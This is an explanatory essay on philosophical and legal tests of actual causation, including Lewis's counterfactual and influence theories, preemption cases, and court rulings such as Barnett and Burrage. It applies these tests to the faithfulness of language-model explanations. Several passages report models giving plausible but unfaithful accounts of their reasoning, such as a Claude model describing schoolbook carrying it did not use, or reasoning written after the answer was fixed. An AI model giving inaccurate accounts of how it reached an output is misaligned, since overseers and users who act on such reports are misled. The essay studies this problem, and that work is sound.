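# Tests of actual causation in philosophy and law, and their use in judging AI explanations

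## What it means to ask whether one event caused another

Actual causation is the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it caused. A test of actual causation is a rule for deciding whether that relation holds in a given case. Philosophers have argued about such rules since David Hume, and courts apply one when they decide whose conduct caused an injury. AI researchers took up the subject later because language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) now generate reasons for their answers, and it is often unclear whether those reasons affected the answers.

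Claims of actual causation are about particular events, unlike general causal claims such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", which describes what smoking tends to do across many people. *The Temporal Logic of Token Causes* (Kleinberg and Mishra, 2010) gives the example of Ravi, who develops lung cancer after smoking for twenty years. The general claim makes it more likely that smoking caused Ravi's cancer, but doesn't settle the matter, because he may also have spent those twenty years working in a uranium mine. Nor does a particular case establish a general claim. A jammed seat belt occasionally kills a driver who would otherwise have climbed out of a burning car, but seat belts generally save lives.

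Philosophers also call the two relations token causation and type causation. VanderWeele (2009) observes that philosophers and courts tend to care about the particular case, while social and biomedical scientists often look for general claims. AI research involves both, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. If an experiment finds that a model's explanations are accurate nine times in ten, a person reading one explanation still doesn't know whether that one is accurate.

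### Conditions, counterfactuals and interventions

A necessary condition for an outcome is something without which the outcome does not happen. A sufficient condition is something that guarantees it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of a locked front door. Using the key is necessary for opening the door without force, but it isn't sufficient, since the door may also be bolted from the inside. Swinging an axe for long enough is sufficient for getting through the door but not necessary, since the key usually works. Many everyday causes are neither necessary nor sufficient on their own. Striking a match starts a fire only if the tinder is dry, and a lighter would also have worked.

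One event can guarantee that another happened without having caused it. If the door is open and undamaged, we can conclude that someone used the key, but the door's opening did not cause them to use it. The same encyclopedia entry distinguishes a *reason why* something happened from a *reason for thinking that* it happened, using the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." Lambert might improve seminars with his lively contributions, or he might say little but be good at predicting which seminars will be good. His presence is excellent evidence of a good seminar in both cases, but it is why the seminar was good only in the first. The same distinction applies to AI explanations. A model can give excellent reasons for thinking that its answer is correct even if none of them is the reason why it produced that answer.

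A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened if something had been different, such as "if Ravi had never smoked, he would not have developed cancer." When an outcome would not have occurred without an event, the outcome counterfactually depends on the event. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) takes his remark that "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference" as the guiding thought of the whole approach. Empiricist philosophers had long avoided this approach because a counterfactual concerns something that never happened, and it was unclear to them what could make it true. Lewis had a formal answer, which is best explained with the but-for test.

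When we ask what would have happened without an event, we have to keep the earlier past as it was. Suppose air pressure drops, a barometer falls, and a storm follows. Since the pressure would still have dropped if the barometer had not fallen, the storm would still have come, so the barometer's fall did not cause it. Without this rule, we could reason backwards from effect to cause, concluding that if the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would not have dropped and there would have been no storm. We would then wrongly count the barometer's fall as a cause of the storm.

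An intervention physically makes the kind of change that the rule has us imagine. It sets a variable to a chosen value from outside and lets the rest of the system respond. If someone jams the barometer's needle at "fair" and the storm arrives anyway, that one test shows that the needle doesn't cause the storm. Years of watching barometers would have revealed only a strong correlation. Nobody can intervene on Ravi's past, but a researcher can run a language model again on the same question with a single sentence changed. This is much of the reason the old tests are attractive for judging AI explanations.

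### Who needs a test, and for what

Philosophers want an analysis of the concept of causation. They test a proposed definition against cases in which people's judgements are firm, and a clash with such a judgement counts against the definition. Where judgements are not firm, a philosopher may set the case aside, as Lewis did with cases in which two complete processes each end in the same effect. A philosopher may even reject the concept. Bertrand Russell thought that causation had survived "only because it is erroneously supposed to do no harm" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation*, 2022). No definition is generally accepted. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing mathematical framework for causation defines general causation precisely, but there is still no universal definition of actual causation, and some theorists now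 argue for several notions rather than one.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the Anglo-American legal tradition uses causation mainly to assign responsibility to people who harm others, and this purpose shapes the concept. If a passer-by with a rope within reach watches a stranger drown, the death counterfactually depends on the passer-by's inaction. The passer-by is usually not liable, though someone with a special duty may be. The law also distinguishes "cause in fact", which is whether the act made a difference to the harm, from "proximate cause", which is whether the connection is of the right kind for liability. In *Regina v. Blaue*, a man stabbed a woman who then refused medical treatment on religious grounds and died. She would not have died without the stabbing, but whether the stabbing *legally* caused her death is a further question,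 and legal theorists disagree about whether such questions are ones of fact or of policy.

AI researchers mostly need only cause in fact, because they are checking whether an explanation is true. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) points out that explaining a particular output calls for actual causation, although most of the causal work it discusses deals with general causation. It also notes that anyone who knows the actual cause of an unwanted output can prevent the output by removing that cause. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine a self-driving car that gives a false explanation. Its vision system registers a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its written reasoning reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe that reasoning will look for the wrong fault and miss the chance to remove the actual cause.

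### How a language model writes an answer and its reasons

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The software then adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again, so whatever the model has already written becomes part of the input to what it writes next. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (2026) describes this loop as the typical way current models operate.

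A chain of thought is reasoning text a model writes before its final answer. Developers now train many models to produce one because it improves performance on hard problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) compares models with and without one, using a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without a chain of thought immediately answers "sugar cube" and then fits the riddle to that answer line by line, explaining that sugar is white but looks dark once it is in the coffee. The reasoning model goes through the clues first, tries a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

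The two orders are easy to write down. Let $x$ be the question, $y$ the answer and $c$ the text that gives reasons, and read "$\sim$" as "drawn from the model's probabilities, given". In simplified form, *Post-Reasoning* (2026) sets the cases out like this:

- reasoning first: $c \sim \mathrm{LM}(\cdot \mid x)$, then $y \sim \mathrm{LM}(\cdot \mid x, c)$
- answer first: $y \sim \mathrm{LM}(\cdot \mid x)$, then $c \sim \mathrm{LM}(\cdot \mid x, y)$

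When a model gives its answer before its explanation, the text of the explanation cannot have caused the answer, because it did not yet exist. The sugar-cube model's remarks about coffee, for example, played no part in its choice of "sugar cube". But the *request* for an explanation can influence the answer, because it is in the input from the start. *Post-Reasoning* uses this by instructing a model to state its result and then justify it, in order to get a better result. The software can stop the model before it writes the justification.

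When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning can affect the answer but doesn't have to. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) notes that later computation may ignore the written trace. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this by cutting a model's reasoning short after each sentence and making it answer immediately. With Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the answer changed in only 32% of questions. When it did change, the model wrote another 760 tokens of reasoning on average after the last change. So reasoning that appears before the final answer can still be, in effect, an explanation after the fact.

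It is unclear how far this applies to larger models and harder questions. A model that can answer a multiple-choice question without reasoning has little need for the reasoning it writes. Barez and colleagues discuss the view that on difficult tasks the intermediate steps are part of the computation, so the answer depends on them. They accept that the question may have to be settled separately for each task.

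### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it correctly reports what caused the output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept conflating the two. They described a hypothetical system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed basis for a model's decisions. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon do better with the system than without it because sensible-looking highlights accompany correct decisions, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model decides.

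The same paper concludes that people should have no part in evaluating faithfulness. Anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation, and anyone else can only report whether it sounds right. An unfaithful explanation that sounds right is most dangerous when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge in court who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes how the model actually reached the prediction.

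A model can give a convincing but false account of how it reached an answer without any deceit. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined the internal computation by which a Claude model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined its last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1, which justifies the answer but did not cause the model to give it. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to find its own way of doing them.

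Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) add in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a model has no access to the process that generates its outputs, and that its tendency to agree with users makes its explanations more convincing than they should be. Researchers have no settled way to detect false explanations. They rely on indirect measures whose results can vary between tasks and models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

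Many papers depend on the answer. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 that dealt with chains of thought, and estimated that 21.7% based a method or safety argument on the assumption that the chain accurately describes the model's computation. Among the medical papers, 14 of 35 did. The overall estimate is rough because a language model classified the papers from excerpts, but the share would be worrying even if it were several points lower.

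Barez and colleagues also list requirements for faithfulness, most of which are causal. Changing a step of the reasoning should be able to change the conclusion, the conclusion should depend on the reasoning, and the reasoning should include the critical factors. They add that the reasoning should be logically sound, but this fits faithfulness less well because, as they concede in the same passage, an accurate report of bad reasoning is still faithful.

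Suppose a model turns down a loan application and writes that the applicant's income was too low. The income figure may have made a difference to the refusal and, separately, so may the sentence about income. If the model wrote the sentence after refusing, the sentence did not cause the refusal, but it may still correctly report that the income figure did. If the sentence came first, it may have led the model to refuse, even though the model wrote about income because of the applicant's postcode, which it never mentioned. The obvious way to test whether the stated reason caused the output is to raise the income, leave the rest of the application unchanged, and see whether the model still refuses.

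## The but-for test

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have occurred without it. Raising an applicant's income and checking whether the model still refuses the loan is an application of this test. David Hume stated the idea in 1748. He first defined a cause by regularity, as an object followed by another, where objects like the first are always followed by objects like the second. He then added, "in other words," that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed," which is a different definition. Storms could always follow falling barometer readings without depending on them. Hume never developed the second definition, and until the 1970s most philosophers who built on his work focused on regularities.

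### Closest worlds

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, took up the neglected version, so he first had to say what makes a counterfactual true. His answer uses possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Worlds are closer to the actual world the more they resemble it overall. Lewis writes $A \Box\!\!\rightarrow C$ for "if $A$ were true, $C$ would be true." When $A$ is possible, this is true if some world where $A$ and $C$ both hold is closer to the actual world than any world where $A$ holds and $C$ does not. Put more simply, $C$ holds in the closest world where $A$ holds. Lewis left closeness partly vague, and accepted that this makes causation somewhat vague as well.

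The definition explains why a true counterfactual can become false when a condition is added to its "if" clause. It can be true that a match would light if someone struck it, but would not light if someone struck it without oxygen. Both claims can hold because the closest world where someone strikes the match has oxygen. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, compares worlds to towns. The closest town may have no bank even though the closest town with a restaurant has one.

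Lewis then defined causal dependence. Let $c$ and $e$ be two distinct events, and let $O(c)$ be the proposition that $c$ occurs. Then $e$ causally depends on $c$ if

$$O(c) \Box\!\!\rightarrow O(e) \quad \text{and} \quad \neg O(c) \Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg O(e).$$

If both events happened, the left-hand condition holds automatically, because no world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. That leaves only Hume's clause, which says that $e$ would not have happened without $c$. Lewis thought this dependence was sufficient for causation but not necessary, since a cause may have a backup that would have produced the same effect.

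The but-for test applies only to distinct events. You would not have written "Larry" if you had not written "rr", but writing "rr" is part of writing "Larry" and not a cause of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on counterfactual theories calls two events distinct if they are not identical, neither is part of the other and neither implies the other.

### Why the past stays fixed

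In a backtracking counterfactual, we reason from the absence of an event to the absence of its earlier causes. The storm seems to depend on the barometer if we reason this way and say that the pressure would not have dropped if the barometer had not fallen. Lewis rejected this counterfactual, arguing that if the reading had been different, the barometer would have been faulty and the weather the same. A barometer is small and delicate, so a world where it sticks differs less from ours than a world with different weather.

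People do backtrack in ordinary speech. In Collins's example, someone says that if they had jumped out of the window just now, there would have to have been a safety net, because they aren't crazy. This is a sensible remark about the speaker's caution, but it doesn't imply that jumping would have caused the net to be there.

Lewis decided against adding a rule that causes come before their effects. It wouldn't help with the barometer, which does fall before the storm. It would also rule out backward causation by definition, and he thought that some legitimate physical hypotheses involved it. He wanted the ban on backtracking to follow from closeness. If the laws of nature are deterministic, a world that never breaks them can differ from ours today only if it has differed at every earlier time. So Lewis allowed a small violation of the laws, a "miracle", just before the event in question,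 which leaves the earlier past intact.

Lewis later justified keeping the past intact, but not the future, by arguing that events leave many traces. Suppose Gretta cracks an egg and fries it. A world where she never cracked it, but where everything afterwards is the same, seems to need one miracle for the egg in the pan, another for the shell in the bin and another for her memory. Adam Elga replied in 2000 that one small miracle would be enough. The rest of that world's history would be extremely improbable, with a rotten egg becoming fresh in the pan, but it would break no laws. Elga's objection threatens Lewis's derivation of the rule that we hold the past fixed more than the rule itself. Other philosophers have tried to derive the rule from statistical mechanics or from human agency, and in practice most people who apply the but-for test just hold the earlier past fixed.

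### The test in court

Lawyers also call the test *sine qua non*, Latin for "without which not". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on causation in the law, Michael Moore states it as a question: but for the defendant's action, would the victim have been harmed as she was? According to *Causation* (2021), an overview of clinical negligence by the law firm Stewarts, "would" here means "more likely than not would".

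Courts may not be trying to define causation, as Lewis was. In an entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes a *test* of causation from a *criterion*. A pattern of spots can be a good test for an illness even if the spots are not part of what the illness is. Similarly, the but-for test might reliably indicate causation without being what causation is. Gardner finds that courts are often vague about whether they mean a test or a criterion.

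The standard teaching example is *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital Management Committee* (1968). Three night watchmen who had been vomiting since drinking some tea went to a London hospital. The casualty doctor did not examine them and told the nurse by telephone to send them home to their own doctors. One of the men, Mr Barnett, died of arsenic poisoning about five hours later, and his widow sued. The judge held that the hospital had breached its duty of care but was not liable, because the breach did not cause the death. Even if the doctor had admitted Barnett, there was little or no chance that he would have received the antidote in time.

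In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014), a twenty-year prison sentence depended on the same test. Marcus Burrage sold a gram of heroin to Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, who died the next morning after a binge. Banka had also injected stolen oxycodone, and a toxicologist found several other drugs in his body. A federal statute imposes a minimum of twenty years when death "results from" the use of a drug the defendant supplied. Two experts testified that the heroin had contributed to the death, but neither could say that Banka would have lived without it. One said only that his death would have been "very less likely" without the heroin. The trial judge told the jury that a contributing cause was enough, and the jury convicted Burrage.

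The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction on that count. Justice Scalia's opinion relied on the ordinary meaning of "results from". If a baseball team's first batter hits a home run and the team wins 1–0, the victory resulted from the home run. If the team wins 5–2, it would be strange to say so, although the home run contributed to the score. A but-for cause can act together with other causes. If someone poisons a man already weakened by several diseases, the poison is a but-for cause of his death as long as he would have survived without it.

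At least 46% of overdoses in 2010 involved more than one drug. The government wanted a looser rule for overdoses, under which a drug would count if it contributed to a combination that killed the user. Scalia objected that nobody could say how large the contribution had to be, such as whether it was enough for a drug to make death 50, 15 or 5 percent more likely. The English Court of Appeal considered a related argument in a civil claim over Parkinson's disease, according to a summary by ICLR, a publisher of law reports. The trial judge had found it sufficient that a company's breach of duty made a "material contribution" to the disease, whether or not the claimant would have developed it anyway. The company appealed on the ground that this was the wrong test, and won.

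In *Burrage*, the Court was interpreting one statute, not settling what causation is in general. It left open what should happen when a drug would have been enough to kill on its own. The result also depended a good deal on the standard of proof. Prosecutors had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that Banka would have lived, and a civil jury that heard the same experts might well have decided that he probably would have.

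### What to remove, and what to put in its place

The result of the but-for test depends on what we imagine happening in place of the event we remove. Moore discusses a defendant who wrongly destroys a life preserver on a tug, after which a crewman falls overboard and drowns. We might imagine the life preserver hanging ready on deck, or we might imagine that heavy seas had already destroyed it. It could have saved the crewman only in the first case, and only if someone had thought to use it and thrown it far enough in time.

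In cases of omission, courts replace the defendant's failure to act with what his duty required. CLIC's *Factual causation*, a Hong Kong guide to the law, describes the test as asking what would have happened if the defendant had complied with his duty. The judge in *Barnett* therefore had to imagine competent hospital care, but not a doctor who happened to have the antidote ready when the patient arrived.

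There may be no such rule outside the law. Suppose Suzy steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop without the cake, but she would have been just as ill if she had paid for it. The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer argues that a causal claim has four places, two of which we usually leave unstated: $c$ rather than $c^*$ caused $e$ rather than $e^*$. On this account, stealing the cake rather than leaving without it caused Suzy to be ill rather than well, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. The loan test needs a contrast too, since a model that refuses an applicant who earns £20,000 might also refuse them at £22,000 but not at £60,000.

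The result of the but-for test also depends on how the outcome is described. Suppose a poisoner kills a patient at 3 p.m., and the patient's illness would otherwise have killed him that evening. Without the poison he would still have died that day, but not at 3 p.m. Lewis took the effect to be the particular death that occurred. If Socrates had fled Athens and a lion had eaten him, the phrase "the death of Socrates" would still have applied, but to a different death. This raises the question of how different a death must be to count as another one.

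The commentary to the Model Penal Code, an influential model for American criminal statutes, favours a very fine description of the harm, so the question is whether it would have occurred exactly where, when and how it did. Moore objects that if the description is fine enough, everything causes everything else. If the hospital had admitted Barnett, he would still have died, but under a doctor's care and perhaps at a slightly different hour, so sending him home would count as a cause of his death. Lewis had a similar worry about a man who eats pudding before he drinks poison. The full stomach makes the poison act more slowly and painfully, so without the pudding he would not have died that exact death. Most people would say that the poison caused his death and the pudding made it slow.

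Separating an outcome from its timing or extent in this way often helps. In the UK Supreme Court case *Davies v Bridgend County Borough Council* (2024), Japanese knotweed, an invasive plant, had spread from a council's land into a neighbour's garden before 2004. The council's breach of duty began only in 2013. The neighbour gave up his claim for £3,600 in treatment costs because he would have had to treat the plant anyway. But the court noted that if a claimant could prove that a later breach had increased the cost, he could recover the increase.

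Finally, someone has to choose which aspect of the conduct to remove. Gardner points out that in many legal systems an injured person must show that a motorist caused the injury *by* her negligence, not just while driving negligently. In *The Empire Jamaica*, a leading English case on the point, shipowners sent a vessel to sea without properly licensed officers, and it collided with another ship after the man in charge fell asleep. The collision wouldn't have happened without the voyage, but the missing licence made no difference because he would have been just as likely to fall asleep with one.

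Aspects are not always so easy to separate. In *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, a tree fell on a speeding train. If the driver had kept to the speed limit, the train would have been somewhere else when the tree fell, so the speeding seems to pass the test. Moore suggests that it arguably fails, because an even higher speed would also have carried the train clear. On this view, the accident depended on the train's exact speed, not on its being above the limit. This seems too clever, since the natural alternative to speeding is driving at a lawful speed, not speeding even more. A better reason for not blaming the speeding is that driving fast does not generally make trees more likely to hit trains, so the speed mattered only by coincidence.

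### The gardener and the Queen

Even with these details settled, the but-for test counts far too many things as causes. Suppose your flowers die while you are on holiday because nobody waters them. They would have lived if either the gardener or the Queen had watered them. The deaths depend equally on both omissions, but most people blame the gardener and would be puzzled to hear the Queen mentioned. Moore makes the same point about the defeat of the Spanish Armada, which probably depended on timber in Scotland, oxygen in the air over England, and Martian spaceships not coming to Spain's aid. Scalia similarly conceded in *Burrage* that the 1–0 victory also resulted from skilful pitching and from the league's decision to schedule the game.

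Some philosophers reply that the Queen's omission is not a cause. They add a condition to counterfactual dependence, for example that a cause must depart from what is normal or expected. The Queen's omission fails this condition because only the gardener was supposed to water the flowers. Others hold that what counts as a cause depends on the conversational context, so the same causal claim can be true in one context and false in another.

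Lewis took the opposite view. He wanted a "nondiscriminatory" concept of causation, under which every event that made the required difference is a cause. People then pick out the causes that are unusual, blameworthy or within someone's control because these are worth mentioning, but the rest are still causes. If you ask whom to blame for your dead flowers, there is no point in mentioning the Queen, because she obviously isn't to blame.

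Psychologists and experimental philosophers have repeatedly found that people's causal judgements vary with context. This doesn't decide between the two replies, since people might resist naming the Queen either because the claim is false or because it is true but pointless. Lewis's view makes causation an objective relation, which is an advantage because it would be strange if what killed the flowers depended on what people expect of monarchs.

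The coconut cake is harder for Lewis, because changing the contrast seems to change whether the theft caused the illness, not just whether the theft is worth mentioning. A defender of Lewis can answer that "because she stole a coconut cake" is unhelpful to Suzy's doctor but a good explanation to give someone who hopes that shoplifters get what they deserve. Schaffer's four-place relation offers a compromise, in which context may determine which contrasts a speaker has in mind, but the truth of the claim doesn't depend on the conversation once those contrasts are explicit.

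Both sides agree about which outcomes depend on which events but disagree about how many of those events count as causes. The same issue arises with the loan refusal, which depends on the income figure but also on the instruction to make a decision and on the electricity supply. Leaving out the electricity would not make an explanation unfaithful.

### Proximate cause

Courts have to choose among causes more formally, because someone may have to pay damages or go to prison. They first establish cause in fact, usually with the but-for test, and then ask whether the defendant's act was also a proximate cause. Lord Hoffmann gave a well-known example of why the second question is needed. A mountaineer worries about his knee, and a doctor who examines it carelessly tells him it is fit. He goes on a climb he would otherwise have cancelled, and is hurt in a way unrelated to his knee. But for the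 doctor's carelessness, he would not have been on the mountain. The doctor is still not liable, because the duty to examine the knee properly was meant to protect the mountaineer from injuries that a bad knee might cause.

There is no crisp definition of proximate cause. Moore calls the usual formulas "bromides": the cause must not be remote, the harm must be foreseeable, the route from one to the other must not be freakish. The decided cases are more informative. A defendant is generally not liable if

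- the harm came about through a coincidence, as when a railway negligently delays a train and a flood hits it much later and further down the line;
- an extraordinary natural event intervened;
- another responsible adult freely and deliberately brought about the harm afterwards.

However, a defendant is generally liable even if the victim's skull was abnormally fragile, because the condition existed before the defendant acted. Courts are also more willing to count distant harms that the defendant intended. For omissions, they usually require a special duty to act, which is how they would distinguish the gardener from the Queen.

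Many legal theorists conclude that cause in fact is the only causal part of the inquiry and that proximate cause is really a matter of policy. Lord Denning said of such limits on liability that "ultimately it is a question of policy for the judges to decide". Gardner disagrees, partly because courts treat proximate cause as a question of fact and leave it to the jury where there is one. He also thinks that people who hold the policy view confuse two kinds of choice. Legislators can choose to punish only people who contribute directly to a harm, but it doesn't follow that they can choose which contributions are direct.

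Whichever view is right, proximate cause can only shorten the list of causes that the but-for test produces, so it cannot add a cause that the test misses. If two hunters shoot a third hunter at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, the test counts neither shot as a cause.

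## Preemption, overdetermination and the limits of the but-for test

The two hunters are a case of overdetermination, in which two or more causes operate together and each is enough for the outcome without the others. A loan refusal can also be overdetermined. If a model refuses anyone with a low income or a recent bankruptcy, and an applicant has both, raising the income alone would not change the refusal, and neither would removing the bankruptcy alone. Components inside a neural network can be redundant in the same way.

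The test fails in a slightly different way when causes have to reach a threshold. Collins describes a voting machine that turns on a light once it receives two matching votes. Suppose Billy, Suzy and Biff all press "yes" at once. No vote would have been enough alone, so this isn't overdetermination as just defined. But any two would have been enough, so the light doesn't depend on any one of the three. If Biff had abstained, Billy's and Suzy's votes would both have passed the test. The test therefore implies that a third vote on the same side stops the first two from being causes, which is strange.

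These cases are symmetric, since no shot or vote has a better claim than another to be the cause. Preemption is asymmetric. One potential cause brings about the outcome and thereby stops a backup from doing so, and most people can easily tell which is which. The main kinds differ in what happens to the backup:

- In early preemption, the backup process stops before the outcome occurs. Two assassins, A and B, take aim at a dictator. A fires and kills him, and B, seeing A pull the trigger, holds his fire.
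- In late preemption, the outcome itself stops the backup process. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be.
- In trumping, nothing interrupts the backup process. A major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" and the soldiers advance. They would follow the major if the orders conflicted, so they are obeying him and not the sergeant.

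In all three cases the outcome would have occurred without the event that caused it, so the but-for test finds no cause. This failure is worse than the one with the hunters, because here we know which event was the cause.

Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, grants that the major's voice might block the sergeant's order somewhere in each soldier's brain, which would make trumping a kind of early preemption, but says that for all we know it doesn't. He also gives a version, based on an example of Schaffer's, that rules out such blocking. The laws of magic make whatever happens at midnight match the first spell of the previous day, with no steps in between. Merlin casts a spell in the morning to turn the prince into a frog, and Morgana casts the same spell in the evening. Merlin's spell causes the change, but there is no process from Morgana's spell for it to interrupt.

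### Chains of dependence

Lewis had an answer to early preemption in 1973. He defined causation by chains of dependence, so that a cause could be linked to its effect by steps even if the effect did not depend on it directly. As Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, state the definition, $c$ causes $e$ if they are distinct events that both occur and there are events $d_1, \ldots, d_n$ (possibly none) such that

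$$\neg O(c) \Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg O(d_1), \quad \neg O(d_1) \Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg O(d_2), \quad \ldots, \quad \neg O(d_n) \Box\!\!\rightarrow \neg O(e).$$

In the assassins example, A's bullet in mid-air is the only intermediate event needed to link her aim to the death. If A had not taken aim, her bullet would not have been there. If the bullet had vanished in mid-air, the dictator would have lived, because B had already decided not to fire. So a chain leads from A's aim to the death, but no such chain leads from B's aim.

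Both steps can hold even though the death doesn't depend on A's aim, because the two counterfactuals concern different worlds. In the closest world without A's aim, B fires. In the closest world without the bullet, we hold the earlier past fixed, so A has still taken aim and fired, and B has still given up. The chain therefore works only because of the ban on backtracking. If we could reason from the missing bullet to A's never having aimed, we would conclude that B fired and the dictator died anyway.

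Chains don't help with late preemption. If Suzy's rock had vanished halfway to the bottle, the bottle would still have shattered, because Billy's rock was already on its way. The same is true at every point in the flight, so no intermediate event can link Suzy's throw to the shattering. Chains don't help with Merlin's spell either, because it has no intermediate events.

### Fragile events

An obvious reply is that Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later and in a slightly different way, so that would have been a different shattering. This treats the shattering as a *fragile* event, one that could not have happened at any other time or in any other way. The actual shattering then depends on Suzy's throw but not on Billy's.

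*A question of detail* (2021) provides some psychological support for this reply. When its experiments asked about the specific event that occurred, people's counterfactual judgements matched their judgements about which event was the cause. The two differed only when the counterfactuals were less specific. This suggests that people who ask what broke the bottle have that particular shattering in mind.

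But we don't usually treat events as so fragile. Lewis once postponed a seminar from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. Treating events as fragile also produces far too many causes, such as the pudding that slowed the poison. Even Billy's rock would count as a cause, because its tiny gravitational pull on Suzy's rock slightly changes how the bottle shatters.

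The philosopher L. A. Paul proposed a test that avoids deciding how much an event can change before it counts as a different event. On her test, $e$ depends on $c$ if, without $c$, $e$ would not have occurred at all or would have occurred later than it did. Suzy's throw qualifies because it made the bottle shatter sooner. The pudding doesn't, because without it the man would have died earlier. Lewis thought it arbitrary to treat events that hasten an outcome as causes but not events that delay it. He wanted to count both, along with events that change how the outcome occurs, so the pudding would again count as a cause of the man's death.

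Lewis answered that we can ignore the smallest differences, just as we call a box empty when it contains a little dust. This is reasonable for the pull of Billy's rock. But if Suzy's rock arrives only a fraction of a second before Billy's, her throw makes a tiny difference too. Lewis replied that her throw could still make a much larger difference than Billy's. This reply may work for the rocks, but the pudding made a large difference to how the man died, and most people still don't think it killed him.

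### Duplicate processes

In 1986 Lewis preferred a different solution. Whether Suzy's throw broke the bottle seems to depend on what happened between her hand and the bottle, not on what Billy was doing nearby. We can therefore imagine a duplicate of that process, under the same laws of nature, with Billy absent. The shattering depends on Suzy's throw in the duplicate, so Lewis said that it *quasi-depends* on her throw in the actual case, and he let causal chains include links of this kind. The shattering does not quasi-depend on Billy's throw, because his rock never hit the bottle.

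Quasi-dependence also applies to the hunters. Both shots count as causes because each would have passed the but-for test if the other hunter had stayed at home.

The quasi-dependence account fails in cases of trumping. Suppose a major and a sergeant both order soldiers to advance, and the soldiers obey the major because he has the higher rank. They also hear the sergeant's order, and they advance exactly as they would have if the major had been silent. In that case the advance would have depended on the sergeant's order. The actual advance therefore quasi-depends on that order, and the account wrongly counts the order as a cause.

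Quasi-dependence can lead to a similar mistake about votes. Suppose a machine turns on a light when two votes match, and Suzy votes yes while Billy and Biff vote no. The events running from Suzy's button to the light could be just like those in a vote where she and Billy vote yes and Biff abstains, in which case the light depends on her vote. Quasi-dependence would then count her vote as a cause of the light even when the light came on only because Billy and Biff both voted no. Collins concludes that a duplicate has to include everything that contributed to the outcome, not just one line of events leading to it.

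Lewis eventually gave five reasons for rejecting quasi-dependence. One used an imagined world in which flying objects sometimes make small random jumps. In that world, Billy's rock could have jumped the last few inches and hit the bottle. If the two rocks are just alike, that possible process would match one made up of most of the actual flight of Billy's rock and the impact of Suzy's. Billy's throw would then count as a cause. The example is contrived, but it shows that the verdict can depend heavily on which events we include in a process.

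### Influence

Lewis replaced the theory again in 2000. Instead of asking only *whether* the effect would have occurred without the cause, he asked whether, when and how it would have occurred if the cause had been different. An *alteration* of an event is either the event exactly as it happened or something similar that differs slightly in time or manner. Lewis did not need to decide whether an alteration is the same event or a new one. On his definition, $c$ *influences* $e$ if there is a substantial range of not-too-distant alterations of $c$, and a range of alterations of $e$ that are not all the same, such that

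$$O(c_1) \Box\!\!\rightarrow O(e_1), \quad O(c_2) \Box\!\!\rightarrow O(e_2), \quad \ldots$$

One event causes another if a chain of influence leads from the first to the second. Lewis compared looking for influence to wiggling the parts of an unfamiliar machine to see which other parts move.

If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock, or aimed at the neck of the bottle, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. This comparison also gives the right result in the trumping case. If the major had shouted "Take cover!", the soldiers would have taken cover, whatever the sergeant shouted. If the sergeant had shouted "Take cover!" while the major still shouted "Advance!", they would have advanced.

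If Billy had thrown early enough, his rock would have reached the bottle first, so Lewis has to say that this alteration is too distant to count. Otherwise, Billy's throw would have some influence. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, similar alterations to Suzy's throw are supposed to count, so Lewis needs some way of measuring how distant an alteration is.

The influence theory also misses causes that cannot vary much. Collins describes a version of the magic case, due to Jacob Rosen, in which Merlin knows only one spell and can cast it only at noon. His spell still turns the prince into a frog, but the spell has no nearby alterations with which the outcome could vary. If he casts nothing, Morgana's spell has the same effect at the same time. Trumping cases are therefore counterexamples to this theory too when the cause can only occur or not occur.

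Lewis's influence theory has the opposite problem of counting too many events as causes. In an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, heavy rain in December delays a forest fire from January to February. The rain influences when and how the forest burns, so the theory makes it a cause of the fire. Bennett thought it caused only the delay.

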